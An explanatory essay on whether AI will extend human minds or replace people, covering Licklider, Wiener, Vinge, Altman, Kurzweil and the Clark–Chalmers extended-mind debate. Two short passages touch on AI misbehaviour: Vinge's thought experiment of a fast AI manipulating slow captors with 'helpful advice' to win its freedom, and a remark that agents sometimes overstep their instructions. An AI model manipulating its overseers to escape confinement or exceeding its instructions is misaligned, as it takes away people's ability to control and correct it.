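# AI as an external brain and whether it will be integrated into human thinking

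## The two predictions and where they come from

There are two opposite predictions about how AI will affect human thinking, both decades older than the current technology. The first is that AI will become part of how people think, as smartphones arguably have, and its abilities will in effect be human abilities. The second is that a capable AI would gain nothing from working with people because they are too slow, so the AI or its owner would arrange the work so that none of it has to wait for a person.

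A land surveyor drives to a site that she has visited twice but still could not find without her phone. The phone reminds her of a meeting at three. Afterwards she tells an AI assistant roughly what she wants to say to a client who has not paid, and it drafts a letter that she trims and sends. The assistant might be a tool, like a pen, or a partner, like a junior colleague. Or it might by now be part of her, in which case she alone wrote the letter. The answer matters because assistants keep improving. Each improvement makes her more capable if the assistant is part of her, but if it is a partner, someone will eventually ask whether she is still needed.

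### Tool, offloading, extension, integration, replacement

Arguments on this subject often mix up several relations between a person and a device, which the surveyor's drive to the site can illustrate. If she looks at the map on her phone and picks the roads herself, she is using a tool. If she relies on the phone for the route so that she never has to learn it, she is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. An object can do this job without thinking, as a shopping list does.

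Extension is a stronger, philosophical claim that the route in the phone is literally part of her memory, just as a route she had learned by heart would be. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this view famous as the extended mind. Integration is a matter of engineering and of degree. It means linking a person and an AI so closely and constantly that the two work as one thinking system. Replacement means that a drone surveys the site instead of her, and she may have to look for other work.

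A person can offload a lot without any integration, as people do when they keep phone numbers in an address book. Replacement can feel like offloading while it is happening, because both involve handing over one task after another, but with replacement the person is eventually no longer needed for the work.

### From symbiosis to the merge

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) is the classic statement of the first prediction. It took its model from biology. The fig tree depends on one insect for pollination, and the insect's larva depends on the fig for food, so neither can do without the other. Licklider, a psychologist by training, hoped for a similar partnership between brains and computers. He also had a practical reason. In 1957 he had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. When he compared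 six experiments on speech, he spent several hours calculating to put the figures in a common form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. Machines could do this preparatory work, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

Licklider wrote that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices", flexible but slow, and the large computers of 1960 were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. He proposed time-sharing, in which one computer divides its time among many users. This doesn't make the person any faster, but it reduces the cost of waiting for them, which may be enough.

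Licklider's paper is the founding paper of the hopeful view, but it also contains most of the other prediction. He did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years". He also described a less happy arrangement that already existed, in systems that engineers had meant to automate completely. Human operators stayed on in these systems mainly to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

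Two months later the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published a darker account of the same difference in speed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that people can in theory criticise and correct what a machine does, but that the correction may come long after it matters, as when a driver reacts too late to avoid hitting a wall. Wiener was worried about control, and did not argue that anyone would remove people for efficiency. He thought that for a long time the brain would be better than the machine at some level, even if that level kept moving up. But he saw a contradiction in wanting a servant who is both clever and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

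In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962), an engineer whose group later built the first computer mouse, imagined an architect designing a building on a hillside with the help of a computer he called a "clerk". The computer calculates, for example, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart argued that this architect would differ only in degree from anyone alive, because language, tools, methods and training have already augmented everybody. Someone writing a long memo, for instance, already thinks with the help of a pencil and several drafts.

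Engelbart wrote that augmentation does not change a person's native intelligence, and that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of the person together with their language, tools and methods. This leaves open how much of that intelligence the person supplies. In 1962 the person supplied nearly all of it, but nothing in Engelbart's framework requires that to stay true.

Three decades later, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge described combining people and computers as a possible route to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called this intelligence amplification and thought it would probably be easier than building AI from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written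 intelligence test. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments to see what they could do, and he thought links between people and computers might one day become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.

The same paper contains a thought experiment that points the other way. You are locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Vinge was arguing against the idea that an AI could be safely confined, but the argument also applies to working beside one. He had hoped to conclude that amplifying people was clearly the safer path, but he could not. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be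 kinder than one shaped by millions of years of competition.

The best-known version today comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that the merging of people and machines had already begun and was "a few years in". His evidence was that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He thought the merge might eventually take the form of electrodes in the brain, or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called it "probably our best-case scenario" because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it is better to be one team. The alternative he offered was that humanity would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

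In a reply on his own website that December, Hudson (2017) doubted that the merge had started and noted that Altman's picture "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Altman's evidence also has a problem, because his examples all show devices influencing people, and advertisements do that too without giving people any abilities. The surveyor has merged with her phone in a sense worth wanting only if the phone's abilities have become her own, and a feed that spoils her mood doesn't show that they have.

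Altman has continued to consider both predictions. According to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*, his brain-interface company was reportedly valued at $850 million by August 2025, before it had fully launched. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this statement with the 2017 essay and his remarks about whole classes of jobs disappearing.

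### The external-brain argument

The external-brain thesis is the claim that phones, and later AI, extend human thinking as if they were an added part of the brain. The argument that builds on it has four steps.

1. People already think with devices.
2. AI is a more capable device of the same kind.
3. The link between person and device will grow closer.
4. So AI's abilities become human abilities, and no rival party arises.

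The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil lays out most of this in a short radio segment, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). When he asks an audience who has a phone with them, everyone raises a hand. He says people are already reaching outside their brains, and the only problem is that phones are "a little slow". He would prefer the thoughts to simply appear, through a wireless connection between the brain and computers elsewhere. His 2005 book predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026), and he has not changed the date.

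Almost nobody disputes the first premise if "think with" means offloading. If it means extension, the premise needs a philosophical defence, however many people agree with it.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise, though it looks uncontroversial. A map has no task of its own, so when the surveyor puts her phone down, the map does nothing until she picks it up again. Some AI systems now keep working after the person has stopped paying attention, and the two sides disagree in large part about whether such a system is "of the same kind" as a map.

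Kurzweil supports the third premise by comparing people who now say they would never connect their brains to a computer with those who, 20 years ago, did not expect to carry a phone everywhere. This is a fair point about willingness, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can build the connection. He has in mind a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Elon Musk has used the same hope to make the public case for his own implants. How much such a link could achieve depends partly on its bandwidth, the number of bits of information it carries per second.

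In an interview quoted by PC Gamer, Kurzweil said that it will not be us against AI because "AI is going inside ourselves". He is predicting both that AI will be integrated into people and that this will prevent a conflict, but the second prediction does not follow from the first. Other AI systems could still run in data centres, and people with implants would have to share the world with them. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav reviewed the arguments on both sides and concluded that nobody has explained in enough detail how brain interfaces would lead to good outcomes from AI.

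The first claim also has a gap, because a person can be part of a system without owning its abilities. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* accepts nearly everything in the external-brain argument. It rejects the picture of people against machines and predicts one immense connected brain with people as its neurons, but it expects the human contribution to "gradually fade". A neuron is fully integrated into a brain but doesn't control what the brain does. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) also argues that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network, and she warns of dangers including manipulation and surveillance.

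### The slow-component argument

The opposing argument depends on what AI can do without help, and it extends a trend that is already well under way. By late 2026 the relevant systems are AI agents, which are programs that take a goal, break it into steps and carry out the steps with software tools, without a person approving each one. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams with other agents. They also sometimes overstep their instructions, and the methods for preventing this are imperfect.

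1. AI comes to exceed people at most parts of the work.
2. People run at a fixed biological speed.
3. So the person limits any system that the two share.
4. So the AI, or its owner, will prefer a system without the person.

A 2017 reply to Musk in The Conversation outlined how people might be useful in a brain-machine system at first, filling in where algorithms were weak, such as in decisions that depend on context. As the technology improved, there would be less and less reason to include them, with machines developing faster than brains by "a million to one". That figure is more rhetoric than measurement, but it is hard to dispute that machines are developing faster.

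Defenders of the external brain will want to contest the second premise, since a better interface would let a person exchange information with a machine faster. Engelbart observed that people act on the world only through limited motor channels, such as the hands and the voice, and an implant might increase their capacity. But exchanging information faster would not by itself help the surveyor decide sooner whether she agrees with the letter.

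Software development already offers a small example of the third step. Ronacher, a programmer, wrote in February 2026 that when AI produces code faster than people can review it, human review limits the speed of the whole process. One response is to restrict what comes in, and he cites a project called Pi that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people. The other is to have the machine review its own code before a human sees it. He says humans remain in the process because, if machines cannot be accountable, a person has to be able to understand what they produce.

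This matters for the step from the third premise to the fourth, which is the weakest part of the argument as it stands. A slow component can still be worth keeping, because it may carry legal responsibility or be the one whose wishes the system exists to serve. A slow person also doesn't always hold things up. The agent loses very little time if the surveyor states her aim in the morning and looks at the result in the evening, but it loses nearly the whole day if it must ask her before every step.

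The fourth premise also treats an AI and its owner as if they had the same motives. What an AI would prefer depends on its aims. An aligned AI, one whose aims agree with what the people it serves want, might keep people involved because they want to be, however slow they are. But a firm that has a cheaper way to get a survey done can drop its surveyors to save time and wages, even if the AI isn't hostile. Hudson's question about whether the machines will want to bring us with them has no bearing on that decision.

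## When a device outside the head is part of a mind

Taken literally, the first premise of the external-brain argument means that a device can be part of someone's mind in the way that their memory is. The standard defence of that idea is *The extended mind* (1998), by Clark and Chalmers. They joke in a footnote that they are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis". Clark, who is listed first, has written several defences of it since.

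### Three ways to turn a shape

Clark and Chalmers imagine a person at a computer who has to judge whether shapes on the screen would fit into sockets. In the first case, she rotates the shapes in her imagination. In the second, she can also press a button to rotate them on the screen, which is faster. In the third, set in a science-fiction future, she has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer, and she can use either the implant or her imagination.

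She is clearly thinking in the first case, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to deny that she is thinking in the third, where the implant does the same job inside her head. The implant carries out the same computation as the button, so an opponent who accepts that using the implant is thinking has to explain why using the button isn't. The only obvious difference is that the button's machinery is outside her skull, and the opponent can't just assume that this matters, because that is the point in dispute.

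The case with the button is a real one from the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers cite figures that David Kirsh and Paul Maglio published in 1994. Turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Imagining the same turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, so using the button saves about 700. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit, not only to position it. They called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam is different, because the purpose is just to fill the hole.

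Clark and Chalmers draw a rule from these cases that Clark later called the parity principle. A process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would accept it as such without hesitation were it to happen inside the head. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defence of the paper, adds a Martian born with the fast shape-turning machinery in its brain. Nobody would deny that the Martian is doing mental rotation, even though no human brain works like that.

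Clark and Chalmers describe the player and the computer as a "coupled system", whose parts act on each other and control behaviour together. They point out that the player does worse if she loses the computer, just as she would if she lost part of her brain. This is true but doesn't prove much, because a surveyor also does worse without her car. The argument therefore depends on the parity principle, which excludes the car because driving to a site would not be thinking even if it could somehow happen inside her head.

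Clark and Chalmers require that a resource be reliably available when the person needs it, so they partly accept the objection that a brain goes everywhere with its owner and a games console does not. But engineers used to wear slide rules on their belts wherever they went, and brains also lose abilities for a time, through sleep or drink. Clark and Chalmers do not claim that conscious experience spreads outside the head, but much of what a brain does to retrieve a memory is also unconscious.

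### Otto's notebook and Inga's memory

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as processing, can extend outside the brain. Their best-known example begins with Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, just as people believe thousands of things that are not on their minds. Philosophers call these standing beliefs, and they call a belief that someone is currently thinking about an occurrent belief.

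Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that even before he looked, he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street, because the entry did for him what memory did for Inga.

According to Clark, the most common reply is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address itself when he looked. But one could also say that Inga believed that the address was in her memory, and learned it when she consulted her memory. Nobody says this, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto uses his notebook so habitually that the extra step explains nothing about him either.

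Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and he walks there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the twins have different beliefs although their brains are the same, so the belief can't be in the brain alone.

They pick out four features that make the notebook count:

1. Constant use: where the notebook has relevant information, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
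2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he finds there without checking it.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth feature, because a person might acquire an ordinary belief without ever consciously accepting it, perhaps through subliminal perception. The features also come in degrees. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Some files on a person's own computer might pass. Another person could also pass, since one partner in a very interdependent couple may hold some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter at a favourite restaurant may hold a customer's beliefs about which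 dishes the customer likes.

Clark and Chalmers consider several differences between Otto and Inga and judge them all shallow. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't consult her memory while asleep either, and she still has her beliefs. Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that calling Otto's looking "perception" already assumes that the notebook is outside his mind. They add that the robot in the *Terminator* films still counts as remembering when it sees its memories displayed in front of its eyes.

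Inga's memory also has a faster connection to the rest of her mind than Otto's notebook has to his. Clark and Chalmers respond with the example of Lucy, whose biological memory has only a low-grade link to the rest of her brain. She retrieves things less efficiently, but they argue that she still believes the address as long as she can retrieve it easily enough. If Clark and Chalmers are right about Lucy, then Kurzweil's complaint that phones are "a little slow" doesn't rule out a phone being part of its owner's mind. More bandwidth might make the surveyor more capable, but her phone could be part of her mind without it.

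### Connected to a mind or part of one

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have been the most persistent critics. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of concluding that a thing is part of a person's thinking from the fact that it is connected to her. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are connected to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

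Clark answers with a joke of his own in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. Why did the neuron think that there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. No single neuron thinks, yet neurons are parts of a monkey's mind, so a pencil or a notebook could be part of a mind even though it can't think by itself. Clark says that he and Chalmers were asking which kinds of connection make a thing part of a larger system that thinks, and never supposed any connection would do. His argument is the stronger one here, but it depends heavily on the conditions drawn from Otto's case, since they are his description of the right kind of connection.

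Adams and Aizawa start instead from what thinking is, though they admit that psychology has no settled account of it. They propose that thinking must involve states that have meaning of their own rather than by convention. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it should, but people can't give a group of neurons a meaning by agreement. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, as the flag does, so by this standard the notebook is not doing any thinking.

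Clark is willing to suppose that a mind needs some states with meaning of their own, and Otto has plenty of those in his brain when he reads the notebook. But Clark denies that every part of a mind must have them. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages of text, which they can call up and read later. The stored words mean what they do only by convention, yet it would be odd to say that the pictures were not part of the Martians' memory. This seems to defeat the objection about borrowed meaning, at least for anyone who would count a photographic memory of a page as memory.

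Terry Dartnall raised a related worry with Clark. Suppose someone has a chip in her head containing a treatise on nuclear physics, perhaps in a language she can't read, but doesn't know nuclear physics. Clark replies that people can learn a Latin text by heart without understanding it, and that this is still knowledge of a kind. But knowing the words is different from knowing the physics. Dartnall's example also suggests that moving a device inside the skull would not by itself make its owner know what it contains.

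### The mind and its tools

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that thinking depends on the surroundings far more than people used to assume. For example, someone who wants to speak to a friend doesn't need a detailed mental model of the room if the friend is the only thing moving in it. But Rupert denies that this makes the surroundings part of the mind. In his preferred view, which philosophers call embedded cognition, Otto uses his notebook, but his mind doesn't extend beyond his body. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, say that the extended mind view differs from embedded cognition in one claim, that things outside the body can be "literal parts of the agent's mind", which defenders of embedded cognition reject.

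Rupert draws an analogy with history. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if embedded cognition explains everything the extended mind hypothesis does, we should prefer it because it requires less revision of what we already believe.

He also argues that notebooks and memories are too different for a science of memory to treat them as one kind of thing. In one type of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, then have to learn the new couples after being told that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the second list more slowly than they would a list of new names, because the old pairs get in the way. The old list doesn't interfere when someone writes the new one in a notepad. People also remember a pair of words, such as "cow" and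 "ball", better if they make up their own sentence connecting them than if they read someone else's, whereas a notepad keeps both sentences equally well. And people easily hold a conversation from memory, but could hardly do so if they had to flip through written notes to follow it.

Clark's answer to a similar complaint from Adams and Aizawa applies here. He thinks it is enough that a person typically trusts the information and that it guides her choices and reasoning in roughly the usual ways, and he never claimed that notebooks and brains store things in the same way. An alien with perfect recall would not learn couples as humans do either, but nobody would conclude that it had no beliefs. Clark admits that he has no further argument for anyone whose intuitions differ.

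Which of them is right seems to depend on what one wants to explain. Rupert's differences don't matter if one only wants to know why Otto went to 53rd Street, but they are what a psychologist studies when asking why people forget. A category that included notepads would be useless for that research.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that the parts of a brain have evolved to cooperate, but other people can reach anything outside the head, and some of them want to deceive. People therefore check what they find there. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, argues that this is a problem for Clark and Chalmers, because the more carefully a person checks a source, the less automatically she endorses it. On the Internet, for example, he would compare the first search result with other sites. He thinks that even a diary is easier to tamper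 with than a brain.

Clark replies that people often don't check. Viewers of a film clip can miss large changes to a scene while they are attending to something else, and he thinks this happens because they treat the scene as a reliable memory store. He accepts that if Otto began to suspect someone of altering his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Parsell adds that checking need not take attention, because the brain might do it as a by-product of how it works, or people might leave it to something in their surroundings. These replies save the theory but make it less appealing, because when a source deserves checking, a careful user is less likely to have an extended mind than a gullible one.

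In later work Sterelny treats the extended mind as a special case of niche construction, the process by which organisms change their surroundings and then adapt to the result, as beavers do when they build dams. As Colombetti and Krueger explain in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, he places supports for thinking on three scales: how far a person trusts them, how closely they and the person have become adjusted to each other, and how many people share them. A professional cook and her knives, for example, are closely adjusted to each other. The plot summaries that hung backstage in Elizabethan theatres supported a whole cast, who had only their own parts and little time to rehearse. Otto's notebook is an extreme case, because it is trusted, personal and unshared. Sterelny sees no clear error in giving such cases their own name, but he thinks that any boundary around them is arbitrary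 and that concentrating on them hides the other ways in which people rely on their surroundings.

### Where the mind would stop

If a notebook can hold beliefs, it is hard to say which other objects can't. Philosophers call this worry "cognitive bloat", and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) lists it among the main objections to the theory. Rupert's version uses directory enquiries, the telephone service that gives out people's numbers. Otto can always call it, it is easy to reach, and he believes whatever number the operator gives him. By the first three conditions, he already believes the right number for every listed person in the country, which is absurd. By the same reasoning, people would already believe things on a trusted website that they have never read.

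The fourth condition blocks this result, because Otto never consciously accepted all those numbers. But Rupert thinks it creates a serious problem. Conscious acceptance happens in the head, so the inner Otto gains a special authority over what belongs to his mind, and it becomes natural to describe the notebook as a tool he uses. Clark's reply to another critic, Keith Butler, helps here. Butler had objected that the brain always makes the final decision about what a person does. Clark asks whether the mind would shrink to the frontal lobes if they turned out to make the final decisions within the brain. Inga's stored memories don't decide anything either, and they are still part of her mind.

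Clark and Chalmers can also reply more simply that the first condition is harder to meet than Rupert allows. They count it as evidence against extension if a person sometimes says "I don't know" without looking. Otto never says this until he has checked his notebook. Most people, asked for a stranger's telephone number, say that they don't know it but could find out. Looking up a single fact on a website is no different, and once someone has read and accepted the fact, she has an ordinary belief in her head. Clark says that a book in his home library wouldn't count. Nor would access to Google on a mobile phone, he says, because people don't automatically endorse what it turns up. This reply depends on people's habits, however. A person who always looked things up before admitting ignorance, and never doubted the answer, would be much closer to Otto. Language models are a harder case still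 because nobody has endorsed their answers in advance.

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook is as much a part of his mind as the standing beliefs in his brain, but concludes that neither is strictly part of it. On her view, a mind consists of what a person is thinking and feeling at the moment. The notebook affects what Otto does only by affecting the beliefs he has in mind at the time. If Twin Otto misread his handwriting as 53rd Street, for example, he would walk to 53rd Street.

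She uses two cases to show how far the mind would otherwise spread. In the first, Otto shares his notebook with his twin Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. Their minds would then overlap, and Otto would have no special access to some of his own beliefs. Clark replies that if scientists found a way to read his memories, the memories would still be his.

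In the second case, an evil demon controls what Elsa believes. He is always there, his messages need no decoding, and she can't help accepting them. She once gave him permission because she mistook him for a good spirit. The demon therefore meets all four conditions and should count as part of her mind. Yet if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she seems to be wondering about a demon like this.

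Gertler's own solution leaves everything that Inga knows but isn't currently thinking about outside her mind. Clark and Chalmers had already objected that this would break up the self over time. Gertler replies that a person's thoughts can belong together because they have a common source, as cars from one factory do, although the factory is not itself a car. Most people will probably find it easier to accept the notebook as part of a mind. But one can reject her solution and still worry about Elsa. The four conditions concern how a person uses a source and how far she trusts it. They leave out who controls the source and for what purpose, which is a serious omission for a device that someone else can alter remotely.

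### What depends on the literal claim

Clark says that he and Chalmers never claimed that extended minds are common. They argued that minds would extend in circumstances that are easy to imagine, and left open whether this ever happens. So their paper alone can't establish that people already literally think with their phones, because that depends on how people use them.

Much of what people say about AI and thinking doesn't depend on the claim that a device is literally part of a mind. The surveyor may write better letters with an assistant, lose the habit of writing them herself, and be unable to work when it breaks down. Rupert could accept all of this as easily as Clark. The philosopher Mark Sprevak, whom Colombetti and Krueger cite, found that the two theories are about equally useful to cognitive science as explanations. Colombetti and Krueger doubt that the dispute can get much further,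 since each side chooses criteria to suit its own intuitions.

The choice between the two descriptions matters more when we ask whose abilities these are. If the assistant is a tool, the surveyor is a person of ordinary ability with an excellent tool, and she loses no part of herself when its owner withdraws it. If it is part of her mind, its skill at writing letters may be hers in the way her memory is, and taking it away might be closer to injuring her. The external-brain argument relies on something like the second description when it moves from what AI can do to what humans can do.

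Its final claim, that no rival party arises, would not follow even if Clark and Chalmers were right about everything. An AI agent could be part of the surveyor's mind while she uses it and work for someone else when she stops. She could also lose her job even if the agent were literally part of her mind, because a firm can compare costs without deciding where her mind ends.

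## Whether phones and AI assistants meet the conditions

A phone does too many different jobs for there to be one answer to whether it is part of its owner's mind. The surveyor's phone holds her contact list and gives her a search engine, a chatbot that saves facts about her between conversations, and an agent that can work for hours without her. The four conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's notebook give a different result for each.

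### Four devices

The surveyor never rings a client without her contact list, so the list easily meets the first condition, constant use. If a colleague asks whether she has a client's number, she says yes before she looks. When she would need a search engine to answer a question, she is more likely to say that she doesn't know but can find out, which Clark and Chalmers treat as evidence against extension. People differ in how they use chatbots, but someone who opens one before writing any letter may rely on it as much as Otto relies on his notebook. The agent fails this condition because its main attraction is that she can ask it to compile a report and drive to a site without having to keep using it.

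The second condition, easy access, is the easiest to meet. The contact list works anywhere, and the search engine and the chatbot need only a signal. But if she wants the figures for her report at eleven and the agent doesn't finish until three, she has to wait, as she would for a colleague.

She also endorses the number in her contacts automatically, dialing it without wondering whether it is right. Clark thought that people don't treat search results this way. The chatbot is a mixed case, because she will probably accept a fact it has saved, such as the name of the client who never answers e-mails, as she would accept her own memory, but she would be unwise to accept its answer about how long she has to sue over an unpaid bill so readily.

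The devices differ most on past endorsement. The client's number meets this condition because she typed it in herself, but any entries that her phone may have copied from her e-mail without her noticing do not. The contents of a search engine fail because nobody has accepted them in advance. She told the chatbot the facts that it saved, but the software selected and worded them, so it may hold a version that she never accepted. The chatbot's new answers fail because they did not exist until she asked. With the agent, she has accepted only the task in advance.

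| Condition | Contact list | Search engine | Chatbot with saved facts | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | Often, but people say "I don't know" first | Depends on the user | No |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, with a signal | Yes, with a signal | Only once it has finished |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Unwise for many results | Reasonable for saved facts, risky for new answers | Risky |
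| Past endorsement | Yes, for numbers she entered | No | Partly for saved facts, no for new answers | Only of the task |

The contact list meets the conditions about as well as Otto's notebook, but the surveyor uses it differently. Otto reads the address and then walks there, whereas she taps a name and the phone dials, so she may not have seen the number since she entered it. It sounds strained to say that she has a belief about what the number is, although Inga also has beliefs that she hasn't thought about for years.

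More capable devices meet the conditions less well. This is a problem for anyone who hopes AI's abilities will become human abilities in the way that the notebook's contents became Otto's beliefs.

### Trusting the assistant or checking it

Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition for AI because there seems to be no good way to meet it. If the surveyor accepts whatever the assistant produces, she takes on its errors as her own beliefs. If she checks it, she is treating it as a source, which people don't normally do with their own memories. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended", much the same complaint that Parsell had made about the Internet. They cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly rated their confidence at 80 to 100 per cent, whether they were right or wrong.

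Those models are now old, and better ones would remove part of the problem. A memory doesn't have to be perfect. Twin Otto believes the address in his notebook even though it is wrong. People also use pocket calculators without checking them. If an assistant made fewer mistakes than the surveyor in converting feet to metres, she would be sensible to stop checking its conversions. The dilemma would then disappear for conversions, but she would still have to know which other kinds of question she could safely leave unchecked.

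An assistant's high average accuracy may not help a user decide which answers to check. If it is right 99 times in 100 and sounds just as sure when it is wrong, she has no cue to doubt it. People often have some sense of when their own memory is shaky, and Margondai and colleagues argue that human experts, though imperfect judges of themselves, typically know where their competence ends. They cite a theoretical argument that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities will unavoidably invent some rare facts. They also cite work that attributes inventions to training and testing methods that reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. The second cause looks easier to fix, since developers choose what to reward. A model can also look up a rare fact instead of relying on what it absorbed in training.

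Even a perfectly reliable assistant would fail the fourth condition. Like the telephone operator in Rupert's example, it would give answers that its user had not already accepted. The surveyor could know almost anything a few seconds after asking, which may be all she wants, but she would be learning it rather than remembering it.

Her trust also rests on the version of the assistant that she has used. Otto's notebook will contain the same address tomorrow unless someone changes it, but the developer of an assistant can replace the model overnight. The old model's accuracy is only limited evidence that the new one will be accurate.

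### Whether AI is the same kind of device

The second premise of the external-brain argument was that AI is a more capable device of the same kind as the ones people already think with. An AI produces something new, while a notebook stores what its owner put there, but by itself this difference is a weaker objection than it seems. The button in Tetris also produces something new to the player, a picture of the turned shape, and Clark and Chalmers count that as part of her thinking. They drew the four conditions from a case about beliefs. For a process such as turning a shape or drafting a letter, the relevant test is the parity principle, and drafting passes it easily because everyone would call it thinking if it happened in the surveyor's head.

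But the parity principle shows only that the drafting is thinking, not whose thinking it is. This question hardly arose with older devices, because a notebook can't think alone, so any thinking it is part of must be Otto's. An AI system can draft the whole letter without the surveyor, so the thinking might be the system's. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) regard AI's ability to carry out kinds of cognitive process itself as the crucial difference between it and the notebook. They add that the parity argument fails when a device gives someone an ability that no brain has ever had, because there is no inner process to compare it with. Clark's example of a Martian born with abilities that humans lack is one way around this difficulty, but it relies heavily on readers' intuitions about Martians.

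Hernández-Orallo and Vold still think AI can extend a mind, and they propose a different test. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that improves her thinking while it is coupled to her. When she loses it, all of the benefit disappears, and she may end up worse off than before she had it. They distinguish extension from outsourcing, where the system does the task and gives her the result, and from internalisation, where she learns the method from the system and no longer needs it.

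They use translation to illustrate all three. Someone who has a program translate a novel has outsourced the job. If she studies the result and picks up elegant phrasing, she has internalised something. It is extension if she works with the program sentence by sentence, learning where it fails and correcting what makes no sense, so that together they can translate much better than either could alone.

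Margondai and colleagues prefer this account because it does not require automatic endorsement. The translator extends her mind while checking the program's work, so the dilemma about trust doesn't arise. But the definition is very broad. Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that even the sun can be an extender for someone who finds her way by it. Whether something counts as an extender then depends almost entirely on how close the coupling has to be, and they admit that the lines are sometimes blurry.

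They are firmer that the program must not be autonomous, which they call "crucial" because otherwise the person and the program are collaborating. This rules out the surveyor's agent, however useful it is. The same language model can be an extender when she works through a difficult letter with it line by line, but not when she leaves it to compile the report.

### Between a tool and a colleague

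*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) introduces the term "midtended cognition" for cases in which an AI's contributions become part of the process by which a person intentionally makes something, and she keeps some sense that the result is her own. It is called midtended because it lies between what she intends from within and what extends into her surroundings. The paper illustrates the idea with a conversation in which a colleague does what the AI would do. A person at a conference is explaining that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too difficult in a way she can't find the word for. The colleague suggests "abstruse", and she agrees and carries on, so the opinion is still hers although somebody else supplied the word.

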